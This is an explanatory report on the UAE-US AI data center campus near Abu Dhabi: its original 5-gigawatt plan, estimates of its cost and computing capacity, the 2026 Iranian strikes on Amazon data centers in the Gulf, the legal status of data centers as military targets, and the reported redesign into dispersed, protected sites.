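# The UAE's revision of its 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi AI data center plan after the Iranian attacks

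## The original plan for one 5-gigawatt campus

The UAE–US AI Campus is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building near the city of Abu Dhabi with American technology companies. The two countries' presidents, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan and Donald Trump, unveiled the project on 15 May 2025. The plan was for a single 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest of its kind outside the United States. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and in March Iranian attacks damaged data centers in the Gulf. By September Emirati officials were redrawing the plan, and the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, according to sources who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits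 Times, 2026).

### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, do most of the computing. They sit close together in racks so they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large units outside the building release the heat.

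The industry measures data centers by power rather than by floor area or number of chips. Chips change from year to year, but the electricity and cooling at a site limit how many of any kind it can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough to power a city like San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

A data center's power can be counted as IT power, which reaches the servers, network equipment and storage, or as total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts total power at peak at 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon and Google that run cloud computing at very large scale, and 1.4 times for most others. A data center with a total supply of 1 GW can therefore give its IT equipment only about 710 to 830 MW. The official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's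 *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gave the campus "5GW of capacity for AI data centers". This could mean either IT power or total power, and the difference affects the price.

The computers do two kinds of work: training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread a training run over hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which work on one problem and must keep exchanging results. Inference takes something like 100 trillion calculations per answer. Because it consists of many small, separate jobs, it matters much less whether the chips are in one place.

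### The announcement and the partners

The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which six companies announced on 22 May 2025, a week after the presidents' ceremony. It was named after Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure in the United States. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported in September 2026 that the campus had stopped using the name.

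SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the companies' joint release, gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW. In October 2025, G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the project, said it expected Stargate UAE's full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The joint release set no date for the campus's other 4 GW. The campus was to run on nuclear, solar and gas power and include a science park.

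Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so the company is closely tied to the state. G42 pays for and builds the first gigawatt, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the UAE is betting big on AI*. Khazna Data Centers, which G42 majority-owns, does the construction. Khazna already ran 29 data centers in the UAE, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*.

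OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, are to operate the cluster. Nvidia supplies the Grace Blackwell GB300 computers, and Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is also a partner, but the joint release does not specify its role.

The two governments reserved the rest of the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and by October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, among others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). In a statement included in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services throughout the region".

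### How much computing, and at what price

Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that Stargate UAE, at 1 GW of IT power, would have a computing capacity of 2.02 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an earlier-generation Nvidia chip used as the unit of comparison. Epoch AI adds up the theoretical peak speeds of all the AI chips at a site, in calculations on 8-bit numbers, and divides the total by the peak speed of one H100, about 2,000 trillion calculations per second. The result is not a count of the chips at the site.

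Epoch AI puts the first 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents. The market research firm TrendForce, cited by The Times of Israel in May 2025, estimated that the same 200 MW would run about 1,400 servers with 72 chips each, or about 100,000 chips. Each new chip is therefore equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Five times 253,000 is well short of 2.02 million, presumably because Epoch AI expects the later buildings to get newer chips that do more work per watt.

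The first phase alone would have about twenty times the computing capacity that xAI used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and was trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the computing used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that at that pace, the largest training run two years after Grok 4 would need 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Stargate UAE would be very large but still too small on its own for the largest training run of its day, while the full campus would have been big enough.

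Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, somewhat sooner than G42's three-year timeline. That projection deserves some caution because Epoch AI's latest high-resolution satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war. The image showed two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of others.

Published cost figures vary. OpenAI and G42 disclosed none at the launch, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. A few days later, The National (2025) attributed a figure of about $20 billion for the first gigawatt to OpenAI. The $30 billion that most people now quote dates back at least to January 2026, when *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) quoted Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, on a campus "larger than Monaco that is going to cost more than $30 billion".

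The Straits Times gave $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt only, which is far more plausible than the literal reading that it covers all 5 GW. The literal reading cannot be right. Epoch AI's model estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, including $60 billion for land, buildings and utility works alone.

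Epoch AI's figure for Stargate UAE, $37.9 billion, is still higher than the Emirati figure of $30 billion. Most of the gap may come from measuring power differently. Epoch AI's figure is for a full gigawatt at the computers. If the gigawatt in the Emirati plan is total facility power, it can run fewer servers, and the same model gives $27 billion to $32 billion. Epoch AI also cites $30 billion as typical for a gigawatt of total power. However, no public breakdown of the Emirati figure confirms this explanation, and Epoch AI applies one cost per watt everywhere, without adjusting for local wages, taxes or Nvidia's discounts to buyers.

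### What each government promised

The campus was part of a deal between the United States and the UAE. The UAE wanted advanced chips, but the United States had restricted their export to the country because of its close ties to China. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) commits the United States to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", beginning with the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days. The group first met ten months later, on 26 March 2026, during the war, according to Geo News' *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*.

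None of this licensed the export of chips. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) cited press reports of a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs a year. At TrendForce's ratio, that many GPUs would fill about 1 GW of capacity each year.

According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. A minority stake might satisfy this wording. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had already joined the American Stargate project in January 2025, as CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* records. The pledge was also part of an earlier Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

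The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to keep American technology from reaching buyers Washington has not approved. Two weeks after the ceremony, Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, explained how this would work in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Under what he called a "Regulated Technology Environment," Emirati organizations that acquire the chips must follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

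According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The pledge does not appear in the White House fact sheet or in the Emirati text of the framework. The break also seems to predate the campus, which looks more like a reward for it than an incentive. DW cited a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that dates the break to 2023. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

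### What the UAE wanted

Oil made the UAE rich, but its leaders expect demand for it to fall and hope that AI can replace part of the lost revenue, according to The Jakarta Post's *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (2025). Hassan Alnaqbi, the chief executive of Khazna, compared the project to the airline Emirates, which helped turn a small country into a global hub for air travel. The UAE also planned to use AI at home. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that every government agency and commercial institution in the country would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models.

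The plan was also meant to increase the UAE's influence abroad. Minister Al Olama spoke of offering other countries "sovereign options", meaning AI models that they could adapt and build on themselves, with the UAE as their partner.

The official case for the campus relied heavily on its location. Nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometers (2,000 miles) of the UAE, and in its announcement the Commerce Department presented the campus as a base for "latency-friendly" (low-delay) services to them. This is a weak argument for most present uses. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers 3,200 kilometers in about 16 milliseconds, while Epoch AI estimates that a model takes on the order of 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A user in Mumbai would hardly notice whether the chips were in Abu Dhabi or Texas. Distance matters more for self-driving cars or video games.

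### Why a single site

The companies gave no reasons in their joint release for putting all 5 GW in one place, but in 2025 there were good ones.

Land was available, and Khazna looks for sites with room to add substations, buildings and support systems, as its chief technology officer, Abdulmajeed Harmoodi, explained in Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the making of scalable, sustainable data centers for AI*. Buildings on a single campus can share grid connections, cooling plant, spare equipment and staff. A developer also needs regulatory approval only once, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks a single 5 GW data center might cost less than five 1 GW data centers.

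Training AI models also favored a single campus. Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the American Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, said in McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future* that a new leading model needs many GPUs "in the same data center" working as "one cohesive unit". Links between distant sites add points of failure that can interrupt a training run. Epoch AI saw an advantage in spreading training across sites, because a company can use spare electricity wherever it finds it, but its best guess was that training in one place would remain the norm for another two years.

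A single campus was also simpler to oversee. The Americans' main worry about the deal was that China would end up with chips or access to them, and an auditor can account for several hundred thousand chips more easily at one site than at five.

All these advantages depended on the site being safe. Daniel Benaim, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Reuters after the attacks that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as havens. A campus of this size is impossible to hide. The cooling units have to stand outdoors, in long rows beside the buildings, and Epoch AI's researchers routinely identify data centers by looking for these units in commercial satellite images.

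## The Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded the same day by firing hundreds of missiles and drones at its neighbors, including the UAE and Bahrain, which both host American forces. Air defenses stopped most of them, but over the next two days Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Shahed 136 drones, which explode on impact, struck the two in the UAE. A drone that hit nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain.

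The three data centers are cloud facilities, which store data and run software for banks, businesses and government bodies. None is part of the UAE–US AI Campus, but the strikes on them are the closest evidence available of what a strike on the campus would do.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the attack as probably the first by any military on an American hyperscaler. SMEX, a digital rights group, calls it the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers anywhere. That may be too strong, since *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) points out that Russia and Ukraine both treated data centers as targets from the first day of their war.

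### When the drones hit

Published accounts disagree about when the three strikes took place. MEA Tech Watch's *Gulf AI ambitions enter a new geopolitical reality* dates all three to 28 February, Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) to 1 March, and Hickey, Glick and colleagues' *In the Line of Fire* (2026) to 2 March.

Amazon's notices to customers establish most of the timeline. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) archives the notices for the UAE, with times that appear to be in UTC. Amazon wrote that objects struck the first data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March (4:30 p.m. in the UAE). At 6 a.m. local time the next day, Amazon was still reporting trouble only at that site. By 10 a.m. it was investigating a second failure. The first notice about Bahrain, archived in IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026),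 came three minutes earlier.

The first UAE site was hit on 1 March, and the second UAE site and the Bahrain site failed on the morning of 2 March, Gulf time. It was still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, which may explain why some accounts put everything on that day. Time zones do not explain the 28 February date. It is uncertain exactly when the second UAE site and the Bahrain site were hit, because Amazon gave the times of the outages but not of the impacts.

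Amazon at first reported only "objects" and a "localized power issue", and confirmed drone strikes about 36 hours after the first hit. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility, so its account and Amazon's agree on the UAE sites. Amazon said a drone came down close to its building in Bahrain, but Just Security's legal analysts could not tell whether it had narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

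### How the backups coped

Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. The UAE region has three zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the zones as physically separate data centers that back each other up if a fire or power failure disables one.

On the first day, the arrangement worked. The strike started a fire, and the fire department cut power to the building and its generators. Within a few hours, Amazon had moved most services to the other two zones. S3, the storage service that much of the rest depends on, kept working normally. Amazon wrote that customers running their software in several zones at once were unaffected, although new servers took longer to obtain because of the rush to the remaining zones.

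The second zone failed the next morning. Amazon designs S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, but not two. Customers often could not save or retrieve data, and databases and other services that depend on S3 also failed. Nobody could start a new virtual server anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone, though servers already running there kept working. The console customers use to control their systems also broke down.

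Backup zones protect well against accidents, which seldom affect two buildings in the same week, but less well against an enemy, who can choose to hit both.

The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) lists businesses, financial institutions and government entities among those affected. NDTV named Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank in connection with the outage. People in the UAE could not open banking and food-delivery apps, according to a Guardian report cited by Just Security. MEA Tech Watch reports that millions of residents temporarily lost digital payments or other cloud services. That is plausible for Dubai and Abu Dhabi, but the outlet gives no source and misdates the strikes.

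Amazon soon extended its estimates of how long recovery would take. On 1 March it expected to restore power within hours, but on 2 March it expected to need at least a day. By that night it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery and suggesting that customers move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia. Besides the damage from the explosions, the strikes had cut the power supply, and water from the firefighting had damaged equipment. On 3 March customers could again retrieve newly saved files, but many older ones had to wait for repairs to the buildings. Amazon then stopped posting detailed public updates and wrote to affected customers directly.

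Its customers' notices show that little had improved a month later. On 1 April, the database company MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) still listed two UAE zones as badly impaired. A day later, the software company Kong declared an "indefinite outage" of its Middle East service in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

Bahrain fared worse. Amazon reported new disruption there later in March, according to *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a second zone failed in April and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline. SMEX attributes the further damage to new Iranian attacks in both months.

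### The target list and the threat to the campus

By then both sides were attacking data centers. On 5 March American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers. SMEX, citing civil society reports, says one reportedly had links to the IRGC.

About ten days after the first strikes on Amazon, Iran labeled sites of Microsoft, Google and other American companies "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" and declared them suitable targets, The Intercept (2026) reported. Liu and Eadicicco also list Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and the data analysis company Palantir. Of these, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE. Iran's unified military command, the Khatam al-Anbiya Headquarters, argued that the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war" and that its list of legitimate targets was therefore growing, NDTV reported. In April the IRGC renewed the threat against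 American technology companies and added Apple.

The same month, Iran's armed forces threatened the campus itself. According to The Straits Times, they released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had targeted it during the war.

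Epoch AI had a satellite image of the construction from November 2025, so the location cannot have been much of a secret, although Reuters described it as not publicly known. The threat in the video was new, and the confirmation made the site look more exposed. A missile or drone aimed at the base could hit the campus instead, as could debris from an interception.

Neither The Straits Times nor The Washington Post reported a hit on the campus. At the height of the fighting, the builders added measures to protect workers and continued construction, according to The Washington Post. Satellite images also suggest that work continued during the war, though probably more slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

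### The end of the ceasefire and the July strikes

In late June, a US official said that the US and Iran had agreed to halt attacks and resume negotiations, according to Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. But by mid-July, President Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", and both sides were striking again.

On 21 July, the IRGC-linked news agency Fars reported that the IRGC had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images later supported part of it, showing damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, according to The Washington Post. *IMÁGENES satelitales revelan los daños causados por un ataque iraní* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet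 RT en Español, places the damage at an Amazon site in Zallaq and at a data center of the Bahraini telecom company Batelco in Askar. Both accounts report damage to an Amazon site, but they may disagree on whether the second building belonged to Amazon or Batelco.

Reports of damage also do not establish that the facility was destroyed, and Amazon has not clarified how severe the damage was. The company declined to comment to The Washington Post beyond its service notices. The missiles could have interrupted few cloud services, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

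Amazon said on 15 September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, Markovic reported. That UAE zone had burned on 1 March. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the backup system was built to withstand. Amazon wrote that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering what customers had not moved out in time, as quoted in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon did not say whether the July missiles had destroyed data that it could still have saved in June.

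By then, most customers had restarted elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy. Only customers with no copy outside the damaged sites lost data permanently.

In the UAE, service was still incomplete six and a half months after the first strike. Amazon was replacing equipment and promised news "in the coming months" and, for Bahrain, an update in early 2027. The full UAE notice, in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, lists the third zone among those affected, with no explanation of what had happened to it. Amazon had described that zone in March as operating normally.

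The war was still going on in December, so anyone who builds a data center in the UAE now has to plan for more attacks. The United States and Iran had exchanged strikes again around the start of September. Early in December Trump ruled out further agreements with Iran, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026). *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported that American forces had destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the route by which tankers leave the Gulf. A few days later talks between the two countries had stalled and the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, were targeting the Saudi capital, according to *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026).

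### Why Iran attacked data centers

Iran has given more than one reason for the strikes. In March, state television said the IRGC had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. In July, an IRGC spokesperson called the Bahrain sites "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", according to The Washington Post. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) adds that Iran objected to the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform. But Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, reported a different explanation for the same attack: retaliation for American strikes on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in Iran.

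Outside analysts mostly see a broader strategy. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, argues that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defense missiles and imposing economic costs. Soliman thinks the strikes were meant to make investors doubt that the Gulf was stable enough for AI projects. These aims would have made the data centers attractive targets whether or not they served the US military, though Iran may also have believed that they did.

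### When an army may attack a data center

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack only military objectives, and all other objects are civilian. To count as a military objective, an object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer the attacker a "definite military advantage" at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the rule binds them as customary law. It applies equally to all sides, regardless of who started the war.

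A data center can pass both tests if it stores military intelligence, helps to plan operations or runs AI systems for an army in the conflict, because it then contributes to military action and disabling it would normally bring an advantage. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that a data center with both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds a serious case for attacking one that materially supports military operations, within limits on the harm to civilians. The Intercept compares such data centers to factories that build bombs and warplanes.

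The case in Iran's favor starts with the cloud companies' military contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud contract with the Pentagon, and Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military, according to RUSI. Press reports also suggest that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the campaign against Iran. Just Security's legal analysis presumes that this work ran in Amazon's data centers.

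A military contract with a cloud company does not by itself make the company's data centers lawful targets. The building itself has to serve the military, or be almost certain to do so later, and nobody has published evidence that the buildings in the UAE and Bahrain did. The United States requires its cloud contractors to keep military data on American soil or on its own bases unless an official approves an exception. Just Security's analysts think a Gulf data center is likelier to be used for military AI processing than for storage, because armies want computers close to the fighting when they need fast results. Military use of the buildings is therefore possible, but it is still a guess.

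Under the prevailing view of the law, which the Pentagon's manual shares, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object is civilian. The IRGC's stated reason in March works against it, because an army must find out what a building is used for before attacking it and cannot attack in order to find out. Retaliation does not justify the attack either, since American strikes at Darkhovin do not change what Amazon's servers in Bahrain are used for.

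The lawyers part over what happens if a building did serve both civilians and soldiers. Suppose that one server in ten ran military software. According to Just Security's analysis, the whole building then becomes a lawful target, because its servers share one structure and an explosion cannot pick out the right ones. The attacker must still compare the expected military gain with the harm to civilians, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. There are two views on what goes into that comparison:

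- The United States and Israel do not count the other nine servers, because they are part of the target. Only harm outside it counts, such as injuries to people or damage to neighboring buildings.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross counts the nine civilian servers as well. The attacker must also look for a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

Iran would therefore have an easier time defending its strikes under the American reading than under the Red Cross's.

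Moffet and Travers draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that a drone cannot single out military servers. They argue that an attack on a mixed data center may therefore be indiscriminate and so unlawful. They add that hospitals, water systems and electricity networks may depend on the same building. Their precedent is weaker than it looks because it comes from a manual on cyber operations, where an attacker may be able to choose a more precise weapon. Their point about hospitals and water holds whichever legal view one takes, if the attacker could expect deaths or injuries as a result.

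Amazon could not recover some data, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object. If it does, the destruction of bank records or medical files is civilian damage in its own right. If not, only the ruined equipment and any further physical harm count, which would leave out much of what Amazon's customers lost.

Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. They say there is too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran, but warn that those may also have been unlawful. On the public evidence, the March strikes on the two UAE sites look unlawful because Iran has shown no military use of either building. The damage in Bahrain on 2 March is harder to judge because the drone may have had another target. The July attack seems harder to defend than the first ones because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for about three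 months. A data center that is not working contributes nothing to military action, so Iran would have needed good reason to expect that it soon would.

The campus could be a different case. Iran's attacks put Iran in an armed conflict with the UAE, so use by the Emirati armed forces would matter as much as use by American ones. Such use is plausible because the plan is to connect every government agency to the campus. Training a military AI model there would make the building a military objective during the training, but not after the model had been moved elsewhere. The nearby air base does not by itself make the campus a military objective.

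Moffet and Travers argue that governments have a duty to keep military computing physically apart from civilian computing, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. If the UAE separated them, the military building would be a lawful target, but Iran would have no legal case for attacking the others. Soliman points out that legal questions about data centers with both civilian and military uses matter only if the attacker cares about the law.

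## What is known of the redesign

Almost everything publicly known about the new plan comes from one Reuters article from 11 September 2026, which The Straits Times republished in full. According to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials began reviewing their AI infrastructure plans soon after Iran started firing on its neighbors.

Other outlets reported the story within days but added little evidence for it. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) credited Reuters for the account of the campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) said that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the plan.

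### Who told Reuters what

Six unnamed people spoke to Reuters, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives "briefed on the deliberations". At least four of the six, then, were not Emirati decision-makers. The executives had heard about the plans from someone else, and the official and the diplomat may have too.

The number of people behind each claim varies, and so does the firmness of the wording.

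| Claim | Sources | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE is revising its plans for the 5 GW project | 6 | Under way |
| The project will become a network of data centers across the country | 4 | Likely |
| Authorities may add air defenses and build some facilities underground | Apparently the same 4 | Under consideration |
| The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | 3 | Under way |
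| The first phase will continue, with changes to protect it from air attack | 2 | Expected |
| The rest of the project will go to several locations | 2 | Likely |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data may go inside mountains | 2 | Under consideration |
| Builders will use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | 1 | Likely |

These counts overlap, and the two people who described the first phase may be among the four who described the network. Reuters did not say whether its sources learned of the plans separately. Accounts from six people who attended the same briefing would be weaker evidence than accounts from three who heard from different officials.

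The best-supported claim, that a revision is under way, is fairly safe to believe but also the vaguest. The claim that it will end in a network is somewhat less safe. Only one person mentioned the concrete and the backup systems, but these are the least surprising of the reported changes, since any designer would have taken note when the March strikes cut the power at Amazon's data centers.

Reuters reported that the authorities are still considering air defenses, but it also cited three people who described interceptors and jammers as already part of the redesign. Both could be true if planners are including air defenses in a design that nobody has yet approved.

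Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to finalizing a new masterplan, or how much the changes would affect costs and the construction schedule. It also did not name any new sites or say how many there would be or how large. Its description would fit either four 1 GW sites or forty 100 MW sites, which would be very different projects to build, power and defend.

### G42's reply

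G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned". It added, without elaborating, that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security and resilience standards for critical infrastructure of this size.

G42's reply can be reconciled with the Reuters report. The work G42 had in progress was on the first phase, which two of Reuters' sources expected to continue as planned. The reply would contradict the report only if G42 meant that all 5 GW would still go on the original site, which it did not say. The added protection for the first phase is a slight departure from "as planned", but the remark about continuous review allows for it.

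G42 did not deny that the project would become a network, though it could easily have done so. This is only weak evidence for the report, because companies often describe their plans as under review when little is changing. G42 also had reasons to be vague whether or not the report was true. Details of new sites would help an attacker, and talk of a large redesign might unsettle the American cloud companies for which the two governments had reserved most of the capacity.

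The other partners added little. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" of the UAE's AI plans. SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati advanced technology ministry did not respond. The five companies are partners in the first gigawatt, so they may have had little to say about where the other four gigawatts would go.

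Some later coverage still used the old description. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* described a 1 GW cluster within a 5 GW campus. The article was about G42 chief executive Peng Xiao's hopes of selling AI services abroad, and its description of the campus may simply repeat the 2025 announcement.

In November, government and technology leaders at a conference argued that the UAE had to coordinate power, security and system architecture "from the outset", according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026). That advice would apply equally well to a network of protected sites or a single campus.

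### What moves and what stays

The $30 billion price in Reuters' report is for Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, which Reuters' sources expect to stay where it is. Stan's headline mistakenly says the UAE is "splitting up its $30bn AI data centre", an understandable misreading because Reuters gave no other price.

The UAE would spread out the other 4 GW. These would cost about $150 billion if each gigawatt cost the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first. The headline therefore identifies the wrong part of the project and greatly understates how much money the redesign could affect.

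The headline also links the decision to Iran's naming of the site as a target, but that probably did not start the review. Reuters' sources say the review began soon after the attacks began on 28 February, and Iran's armed forces did not release their video of Stargate UAE until April. The video may have made the review more urgent.

The site in the video is the one that is not moving. If the UAE builds the whole network and keeps the total at 5 GW, a fifth of the capacity will still be near Al Dhafra Air Base, at a location Iran has already publicized. Spreading out the other sites will not make that gigawatt safer, so it will have to rely on whatever protection the builders add.

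It is unclear how much capacity could go elsewhere, because reports use "first phase" to mean either the first 200 MW or the full gigawatt. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) said the first phase was expected to be operational before the end of the year, which was realistic only for the first 200 MW. The photo caption in Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) called the first phase complete in December, when Khazna had finished buildings for 200 MW. Reuters used the term for the full gigawatt. If its two sources meant only the first 200 MW, another 800 MW could also go elsewhere, though Reuters' definition makes this less likely.

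### The possible mountain sites

According to the same two sources, officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They would also build other facilities underground.

Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Reuters noted that mountain ranges run through parts of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, two emirates in the north and northeast. Reuters named them in its own description of the terrain and did not attribute them to its sources. The description shows where a mountain site could go but does not establish that officials have chosen either emirate.

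Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Those projects used existing spaces, but Reuters mentioned no empty mine or bunker in the Emirati mountains, so the builders might have to dig a new space.

The idea seems to concern a small part of the project, since most of the 4 GW is for commercial cloud services. It could still matter for the other sites because it would separate military from civilian computing, which Moffet and Travers think governments must do.

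### The first two buildings

On 8 December 2026, Khazna said it had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the campus and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and safety systems before customers depend on them. Khazna made the announcement at GITEX Global, a technology fair, according to Al Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026).

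The buildings are close to their original schedule. In an earlier update, covered in Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42 had given 2026 as the date for the first 200 MW. On the day of the announcement, about three weeks of the year remained for testing, so the chips may not be in full use until 2027. That would still be a short delay for a construction site in a country under missile attack.

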